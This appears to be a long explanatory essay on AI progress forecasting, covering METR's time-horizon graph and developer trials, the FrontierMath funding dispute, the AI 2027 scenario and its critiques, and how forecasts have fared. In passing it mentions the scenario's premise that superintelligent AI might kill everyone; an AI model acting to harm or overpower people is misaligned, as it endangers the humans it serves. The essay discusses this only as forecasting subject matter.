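METR also measured the usefulness of AI directly. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

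The result seemed to conflict with METR's own graph, which showed that the best models could already do hour-long tasks. But these developers had an average of five years' experience with their projects, and the curve would imply frequent failure on such work. They also had to check and repair what the AI produced. The trial showed only that the AI tools of early 2025 had slowed down a small group of experts, but many readers drew a much broader conclusion.

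METR started a larger version of the trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers returned from the first trial, and this time they took an estimated 18% less time with AI. New recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero effect.

By then the design had stopped working. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. If a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them without affecting the rest, the true saving is 25%. But if the developer withholds every task that AI would speed up, the trial will show no saving. Other developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to say how long each task took.

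METR published the estimates with a warning that they were probably too low, and began to change its methods. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions one alternative, the automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents. Transcripts record what developers do with AI, but without a randomly chosen comparison, someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and the first trial had shown that people make that estimate badly.

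### Donors, companies and a single graph

Epoch and METR both depend on grants. Open Philanthropy was a major early funder of Epoch, which has also done paid work for AI companies. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by TED, gave METR about $17 million as part of a joint project with RAND. METR doesn't take payment from companies for evaluating their models.

A grant can pay for years of data collection that would bring an academic few publications and a company no revenue. METR and Epoch can also release results quickly. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to test a new model on its tasks, while the expert survey by Grace and colleagues took 21 months to get from preprint to journal. But faster release also means that errors reach the public before they are corrected. METR corrected its curve fitting in March, after readers had already seen the February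 estimates. Open data make such errors easier to find, and outsiders have checked METR's trend more thoroughly than most journal referees could.

METR's mission explains its choice of tasks better than its funding does, and no record shows a donor asking for those tasks. METR wanted to detect AI systems that could act dangerously on their own or automate AI research, so it tested software and research skills. Tasks that could be scored automatically also suited its small staff, since testing each model takes about a thousand runs. These choices were sensible for METR's purpose, but they favour the work at which AI has improved fastest.

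METR's dependence on companies for access creates a clearer conflict of interest. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to work with AI companies on regular risk assessments, and by June 2026 METR had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company that disliked the results could refuse access next time, or it could use a right to redact, as Anthropic did when METR assessed its research. The time-horizon graph is less exposed to this pressure because it covers public models, and METR's policy is to publish any estimate it is confident in once a model is public.

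People also move between these organisations and the companies whose models they measure. One researcher on the time-horizon paper had joined Anthropic by the time it came out. Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah, who helped develop the method behind Epoch's index, worked at Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks. In April 2025 three Epoch researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, started Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and aims to automate all work. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and want governments to help pay for evaluation outside the companies. They name METR and Epoch as candidates for expansion, along with their own employer, RAND.

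Kwa and colleagues wanted an intuitive measure, and their graph is so intuitive that it now stands for AI progress in general. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the technology world as "hanging on the latest update to one graph" and told readers that AI was getting twice as good every seven months. But doubling the time horizon on software tasks doesn't make AI twice as good overall. Newsroom America gives the original graph's doubling time as four months, when it was seven. METR has answered such misunderstandings with a long list of questions and answers beside the graph, but far fewer people will read the list than see the graph.

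### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch's most serious dispute over independence concerned FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved under 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%, and Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Until then, few people had known that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

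After a contractor complained publicly in January 2025, Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but outsiders could not check this. Even without training on a test, a company that can see it can use it to decide which version of a model to present.

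Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and Epoch would withhold the solutions to about 50 so that it could compare a model's results on those problems with its results on the problems OpenAI had solutions to. For a harder set added in 2025, Epoch kept 20 problems entirely to itself. It also began to disclose OpenAI's access alongside the results.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had obtained its earlier figure of 25% with a different version of the model, more computing power and an earlier set of problems, so the gap doesn't prove that it cheated. But forecasters had relied for four months on a figure that only the company selling the model had been able to produce.

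## Forecasts written for the public and for governments, 2024 to 2026

Many people learned of METR's time-horizon graph from a story published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's nonprofit. The story described month by month how superintelligence might arrive, and the nonprofit used METR's trend to argue that 2027 was a plausible year for it. RAND analysts writing for US officials reviewed much the same evidence and declined to name a year. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy.

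### A scenario and its audience

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, starting a first draft in January 2024. In the story, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and automates the whole economy within a year or two. Whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the team had found no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

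A detailed scenario is unlikely to come true in full. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening. AI 2027 defends its scenario by comparing it to wargames about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare planners for a war without predicting its course.

The story came with five research supplements and simulation code. According to the project, hundreds of people had reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, reported that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks and that team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. titotal suspected that the story had spread because it was gripping and came with research that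 looked rigorous. After a video about the story drew millions of views, titotal decided to check the code.

### How the timeline model worked

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, used two methods to estimate when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler method extended METR's trend in time horizon, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, while Lifland chose ten years to allow for the differences between METR's tasks and real ones.

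They gave a probability of roughly 40% to steady exponential growth, and about the same to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On that curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.1 and the third 3.7. The time needed for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) / 0.1 months

As *n* grows, this approaches 45 months and never exceeds it. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, wherever it starts. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the two curves give these waits:

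| Starting horizon | Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

A Reddit user ran the project's simulation with the 15-nanosecond start. The most common arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

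In the model, AI also sped up AI research, which brought the predicted date forward on either curve. Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second method, which began with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They estimated when AI would match the best people on those tasks, extended the time horizon from there, and added the time needed to cross several gaps between benchmark tasks and real work.

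### The critique and the reply

titotal objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had allowed no uncertainty in the 10% figure, although it had a very large effect on the result, and had given few reasons for choosing it. There were only 11 data points. titotal fitted two different curves to them almost equally well, and one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months. Six curves that someone could plausibly defend put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

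The second method's write-up described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used the fit. It used the forecasters' own dates for when AI would match the best people, though Lifland said the fit had "informed" them. titotal also ran the model backwards and found it implied that help from AI had made AI progress about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of that speedup was between 3% and 30%.

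The team publicly shared a graph that Alexander had called the scenario's prediction, but it did not come from the model. Lifland confirmed that it was meant to give only a rough sense of the forecast. This is perhaps titotal's most serious point about communication, because readers were comparing new AI systems with that graph to judge whether the forecast was on track.

The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, for finding mistakes. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, it reported that correcting one bug delayed the median arrival date of a superhuman coder by nine months. All the fixes together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler method, using Lifland's settings. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project blamed a bug for the model's poor match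 with the past, and admitted that it hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it.

They kept the superexponential curve. METR defines a task's length by how long it takes people, so an AI that could do everything people can do, at the required success rate, would have an infinite horizon. To become infinite with a finite amount of compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. If such an AI is possible, this is a good argument that the curve eventually becomes superexponential. But it doesn't establish the two assumptions that produced the early dates, that the acceleration has already begun and that 10% is the right figure.

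The remaining dispute was about whether to publish and use such a model. titotal did not object to toy models but had seen people base life decisions on this one, and advised making plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that no one can avoid forecasting. Someone who goes to law school is betting that a legal career will still exist afterwards, even if they refuse to put a number on it. He thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models* adds that titotal was criticising the few people who had perhaps overreacted, when most had hardly reacted at all.

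The two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, but Lifland's personal median was 2030, because he gave some weight to the possibility that the model was flawed or incomplete. The published correction therefore brought the simpler model's forecast close to his own. After the correction, 2027 was much less likely than the original graphs had implied but still plausible, which was all the scenario required.

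### The year in the title

By the time *AI 2027* came out, its authors mostly expected events to take longer than it depicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, and the other authors' medians were later still. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about a fifth of possible futures would be faster.

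A forecast's most likely year can differ from its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to a later date. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that reporters had exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. The group wrote that it had never been confident about 2027 and had stressed its uncertainty several times. It also conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently, and it added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword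 of *AI 2027*.

The reporters made a mistake, but the presentation encouraged it. The website introduced the scenario as the authors' "best guess", while Alexander told his own readers that it was on the fast side. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a participant who had been involved in the project thought that, for such an accessible work, it had been written with unusual care to persuade readers only if its claims were true. The same person objected to the word "bad" in titotal's title. Both titles probably attracted readers by being somewhat less accurate.

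### Four forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025 and changed the milestone. An "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model still relied on METR's time horizons, now to estimate the effective compute such a system would need. Kokotajlo and Lifland then adjusted its output by judgement:

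| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to METR's revised task set and to new models that had continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. This second change was a judgment that no measurement required, and with a four-month doubling time it alone shortens the wait by about six months.

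By August the team wanted to depend less on time horizons, because no one knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods that extrapolate AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the gain's doubling time at five months, and the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20. On these estimates the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

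This target is easier to understand than a ten-year time horizon, but the starting point is very uncertain. The same formula gives the spring of 2030 if uplift was really 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, and September 2027 if it was 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The three methods agreed fairly closely in the full model, which the authors found somewhat encouraging, but the same few people had chosen the settings for all three.

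On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. From this they calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their new estimate also put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario they had published in 2025.

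They now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. With AI at this level, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given only an even chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

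To update the full model, they kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up reached 1.7 in November 2026. The median arrival date in these was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The filtered result needs the most caution because it comes from a small, unusual group of simulations and assumes METR's estimate is exact, although METR gave a wide range.

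How far someone should move from 4% depends heavily on how much they trust METR. Suppose METR was five times as likely to report such a figure if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. Someone who started at 4% should then move to about 17%, or to about 68% if METR was 50 times as likely. The authors also took seriously the possibility that their model was wrong and 4% had been far too low. They tested several explanations without reaching a firm conclusion.

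They published the post quickly because of the urgency and warned that it might contain errors. The post also called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This advocacy gives the project a stake in being believed, but it doesn't by itself discredit the forecast, because people who believe that superhuman researchers will arrive within a year have good reason to campaign for a pause.

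Changes in the forecasters' own timelines offer some evidence about whether their surroundings influenced them. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. It was 2029 when he joined OpenAI in 2022 and 2027 at the end of that year, so most of the change came before he worked at an AI company. Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in the first half of 2024. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

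### RAND's advice to governments

Gopal Sarma, Sunny Bhatt and two co-authors at RAND wrote mainly for US agencies, Congress and the national security community. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text from the lead researcher's outlines between October and December 2025. The team then checked and revised it over dozens of rounds. The drafts contained wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist, so each co-author separately checked every reference before publication. RAND's usual quality review was a separate process.

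Sarma and colleagues found no sign that the models' errors favoured one conclusion, but recognised that different models might share blind spots. Their method is also in tension with their advice that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The review missed a mistake in the published text, which confuses two definitions of high-level machine intelligence. But it did expose the work to people who disagreed with each other, and the acknowledgements thank Cotra, Kokotajlo and Narayanan for their feedback.

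Sarma and colleagues rated trends in compute and investment as robust evidence and specific timeline predictions as weak evidence. They endorsed no date and recommended using forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for. They argued that an agency should identify plausible AI futures that would matter a great deal and that it is not prepared for, just as a defence ministry plans for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. In RAND's own wargames in 2024, participants' recommendations changed dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

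Planning without a date still requires a way to decide when to act. Sarma and colleagues proposed observable triggers that would give reason to revise plans that assume a long wait, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. They tied other policies to different evidence, so that safety rules would respond to what AI can do and employment policy to changes in the labour market.

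Sarma and colleagues' approach suits an adviser whose readers disagree about AI, but it is hardest to follow when timelines are short. By June 2026, METR was reporting that agents could complete some programming tasks that take people weeks, which comes close to the first trigger only months after RAND proposed it. Sarma and colleagues also considered the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 to matter little in practice. That is reasonable for deciding whether to prepare, but those three years could determine whether an agency that needs two years to hire specialists and write rules is ready in time. They also warn that events might overtake much of what they propose.

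Sarma and colleagues gave a methodological reason for RAND's refusal to name a date, which is that no one has a track record of predicting AGI, and titotal reached a similar conclusion without working for anyone in government. RAND's institutional habits may also have contributed, as the comparison with defence planning and RAND's emphasis on objectivity suggest.

### The academic objection

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments shouldn't use probabilities of existential risk from AI to justify policy, especially burdensome restrictions. They considered three ways to justify such a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there are no past cases of AI destroying humanity. The second is to calculate from a tested theory, as physicists do, but none exists for this subject. The third is to rely on personal judgement, but showing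 that someone's judgement is reliable usually means checking it against many similar outcomes, which is impossible here.

The argument applies less fully to timelines. AGI has no past cases either, but forecasters can measure compute, time horizons and research speed as AI advances towards it. They still have to judge how much of each is enough. Of Lifland and Jurkovic, one chose a time horizon of ten years and the other a month and a half.

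"AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, predicts that AI will be as important as electricity or the internet and will spread about as fast as they did. It treats inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it as separate steps. It argues that adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The paper also regards AI as a tool that people can keep under control. It therefore expects economic transformation to take decades, and favours policies that make society more resilient over drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence.

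Sarma and colleagues cite some evidence for their view. Researchers in Denmark found almost no effect of AI on the labour market through early 2024. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with access to GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. Both results involve much weaker AI than today's. Slow early gains also can't settle the question, because the gains from electricity were slow at first too.

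Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project partly about whether to look at AI companies or at the wider economy. The kind of intelligence explosion Kokotajlo describes would begin inside one company, which could automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt AI. Adoption elsewhere could stay slow for some time after the explosion began. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore can't rule it out with their evidence about adoption alone. They also need either their claim about control or some limit on how far automated research can go.

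In a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra replied to the 2024 essay. She disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk but had more sympathy for their standard of evidence than most people who share her worries do. She compared science to a court, which excludes hearsay even when it would help a perfectly rational juror reach the truth. She argued that science has similar rules about what counts as evidence, such as peer review and reproducibility, which protect against researchers' biases and conflicts of interest that are hard to detect one person at a time.

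They also let people with different starting beliefs agree. Suppose one person thinks a danger is 1% likely to be real and another thinks it is 50% likely. Evidence ten times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't moves them to 9% and 91%, and they still disagree about what to do. Evidence 10,000 times as likely moves both to 99% or more. Scientific institutions are designed to collect evidence this strong, which takes time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, roughly eighty years before scientists reached a consensus on it.

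Cotra feared that a similar delay over AI could be fatal. She argued that AI was changing too fast for careful studies to keep up, as METR had found when it tried to repeat its trial of coding tools. But she thought that if governments relaxed their scientific standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI rules. She hoped researchers could establish enough facts about AI's abilities and behaviour to support serious technical standards in time, perhaps because AI would speed up that research too.

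Her comparison suggests a compromise that she doesn't spell out. Courts require far stronger evidence for a criminal conviction than for a civil judgment, and less for a search warrant than for either. A government could likewise require less evidence to make AI companies report how much of their research is automated than to halt that research. RAND's preference for monitoring and triggers fits this approach. The approach would be of little use to someone who accepts the November forecast, because they would expect the critical period to arrive before the stronger evidence does.

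### Forecasts that change what they predict

An AI forecast can affect what it predicts, unlike a weather forecast. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. A prediction that AGI is near can attract money and researchers, which brings AGI nearer, or alarm governments into slowing its development. A prediction that AGI is far away can discourage investment or make officials complacent.

Their documented example is Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly computer chips were improving and became a plan. Making a better chip requires new machines, materials and designs from many separate firms, all of which have to invest years in advance. Moore's law gave them a shared expectation of when the others would be ready. The US Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling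 prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they improved their chips more slowly than it predicted. The roadmaps are evidence that the forecast became a target, but not of how much slower chips would have improved without it.

AI forecasts could also help bring about what they predict, most easily for quantities that companies can plan around, such as compute. When Anthropic forecast powerful AI in 2025, it also asked the US government to plan for much more electricity. If officials believed the forecast and supplied the power, they would make the forecast more likely to come true. A date for AGI is a poorer target than Moore's law, because companies can't check each year whether they are on schedule.

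The AI Futures Project hopes for the opposite effect, a pause prompted by its warnings. It therefore makes its forecasts conditional. The August dates assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is the right way to state a forecast that might change policy, but it makes the forecast harder to score. If governments slowed AI development in 2027 because they believed the project, no one would find out whether superhuman researchers would otherwise have arrived that year.

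## How forecasts from each setting have fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but many shorter-term predictions about test scores, revenue and specific achievements can now be checked. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI, scored 18 months of these predictions.

### Superforecasters, experts and the public

Todd found that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and only company leaders were too optimistic, by a little. Todd had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, in August 2025, so some of the forecasts were his own:

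| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

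Todd's FrontierMath forecast was off by 62 percentage points, equivalent to about a year of progress. Scores move fastest in the middle of the range. On a logistic curve, like the one behind Epoch AI's capability index, going from 32% to 94% is about as big a step as going from 2% to 40%, which took the best models roughly 13 months. In early 2025 no one knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, which he says partly explains the error.

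Todd has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. A finding that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred helps his side of that argument, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. He does report his own failures, and says his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. He also points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They underestimated what AI would be able to do and how much people would pay for it.

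The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 persuasion tournament provides a check that doesn't depend on Todd's choices. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI's scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and its first gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025. The participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

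| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four questions depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so someone who was wrong about that would be wrong on all four. If the questions were independent, these results would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If they were effectively a single question, the ratio would be about 3, which is weak evidence.

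The climate questions are another reason for caution, because experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but the faster progress came only in AI. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air by more than superforecasters did. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

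Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the extended trend. These results give some support to the way Epoch AI and METR work, though many of the questions were about slow-changing quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple formulas do well on those.

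Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. A similar problem arises with timelines. Epoch AI observes that someone can expect AI to do very well on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far off, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree about how well benchmarks measure this progress, so resolving more benchmark questions would not settle their disagreement. A better test is the tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists, which resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

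### Researchers' dates for particular achievements

Surveys of AI researchers have a mixed record. The 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues asked about 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay, folding laundry and playing Angry Birds. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events and judged them "just right" overall. But large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall verdict, and language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

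The worst miss came from the 2024 survey. The median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. Forecasters who followed AI closely did little better. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted one in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success doesn't show that he is a good forecaster, because a fair score would also count his other predictions.

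This miss weakens the assumption that AI researchers can judge which of their field's goals are far away. It doesn't show that the surveys' date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence is wrong by a similar amount, because that milestone covers every task and mathematics may be one of the easier ones.

A less representative group did better over a single year. Its 421 members, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, forecast around the start of 2025 where AI would be at the end of that year. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and half the group expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and for METR's machine-learning research tasks. They were too low for a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high for the programming test SWE-bench Verified (88%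 forecast, 80.9% actual). They also predicted $16 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

This group forecast one year ahead and could see recent models' results, while participants in the persuasion tournament had to forecast three years ahead from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that this group forecasts better than superforecasters.

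### Executives and scenario writers

Todd's rule is that what company leaders predicted within six months usually happened in six to 18 months. But the AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions strictly by their dates, had counted four of its five settled predictions as misses by September. The misses included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

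Both assessments can be right, because Todd treats a prediction that comes true nine months late as a small error, while the Ledger counts it as a miss. For longer forecasts, it matters whether executives' predictions tend to come true up to a year late or take up to three times as long as predicted. In March 2025 Anthropic expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. If the target is taken as January 2027, a year's delay would move it to January 2028, but tripling the wait from March 2025 would move it to September 2030. Six-month predictions can't show which pattern holds, because tripling a six-month wait also adds a year. Redwood Research gave powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance, but thought Anthropic deserved some credit for making a prediction at all. It wished the company had also predicted intermediate steps, so that outsiders could check its progress before the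 deadline.

*AI 2027* did contain such steps. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the story took about 18 months. By July they thought the figure was nearer 75%. The estimate depends on how they average the predictions. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

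*AI 2027* did very differently on different measures, so an overall verdict depends on which ones matter most. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Its fictional leading company had revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. METR's 80% time horizon was almost exactly on the path implied by the team's model, but well behind the path on a graph the team had published by mistake. Naam compared the scenario with OpenAI's and Google's own data on real work, and found that it overstated the length of task their models could do by factors of 111 and 114. By November, according to the AI Futures Project, AI was speeding up AI research by more than the scenario had shown for that date.

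### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, but she overestimated almost every benchmark score and badly underestimated revenue. In mid-January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50% time horizon METR had reported by then was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

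Going from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings, or one every five months. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised her figure because progress might have sped up. Todd had made much the same compromise.

Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That point estimate implied 1.3 doublings in the two and a half months since Opus 4.5, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean AI had barely improved since Opus 4.5, and the high end was already above her 80th percentile for December, so the estimate alone couldn't show that her forecast was wrong. She raised her guess to more than 100 hours because Opus 4.6 had solved so many of METR's longest tasks with ten months of the year left.

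Cotra may have raised her forecast too far. On the tasks METR introduced in November, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a working week. If METR measures no longer horizon by the end of the year, her January median will have been too low by 0.7 doublings, or less than three months of progress at METR's latest rate, and her March guess too high by 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months. The comparison is rough because the November tasks are a different mixture. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, so that forecast and Cotra's could both be right.

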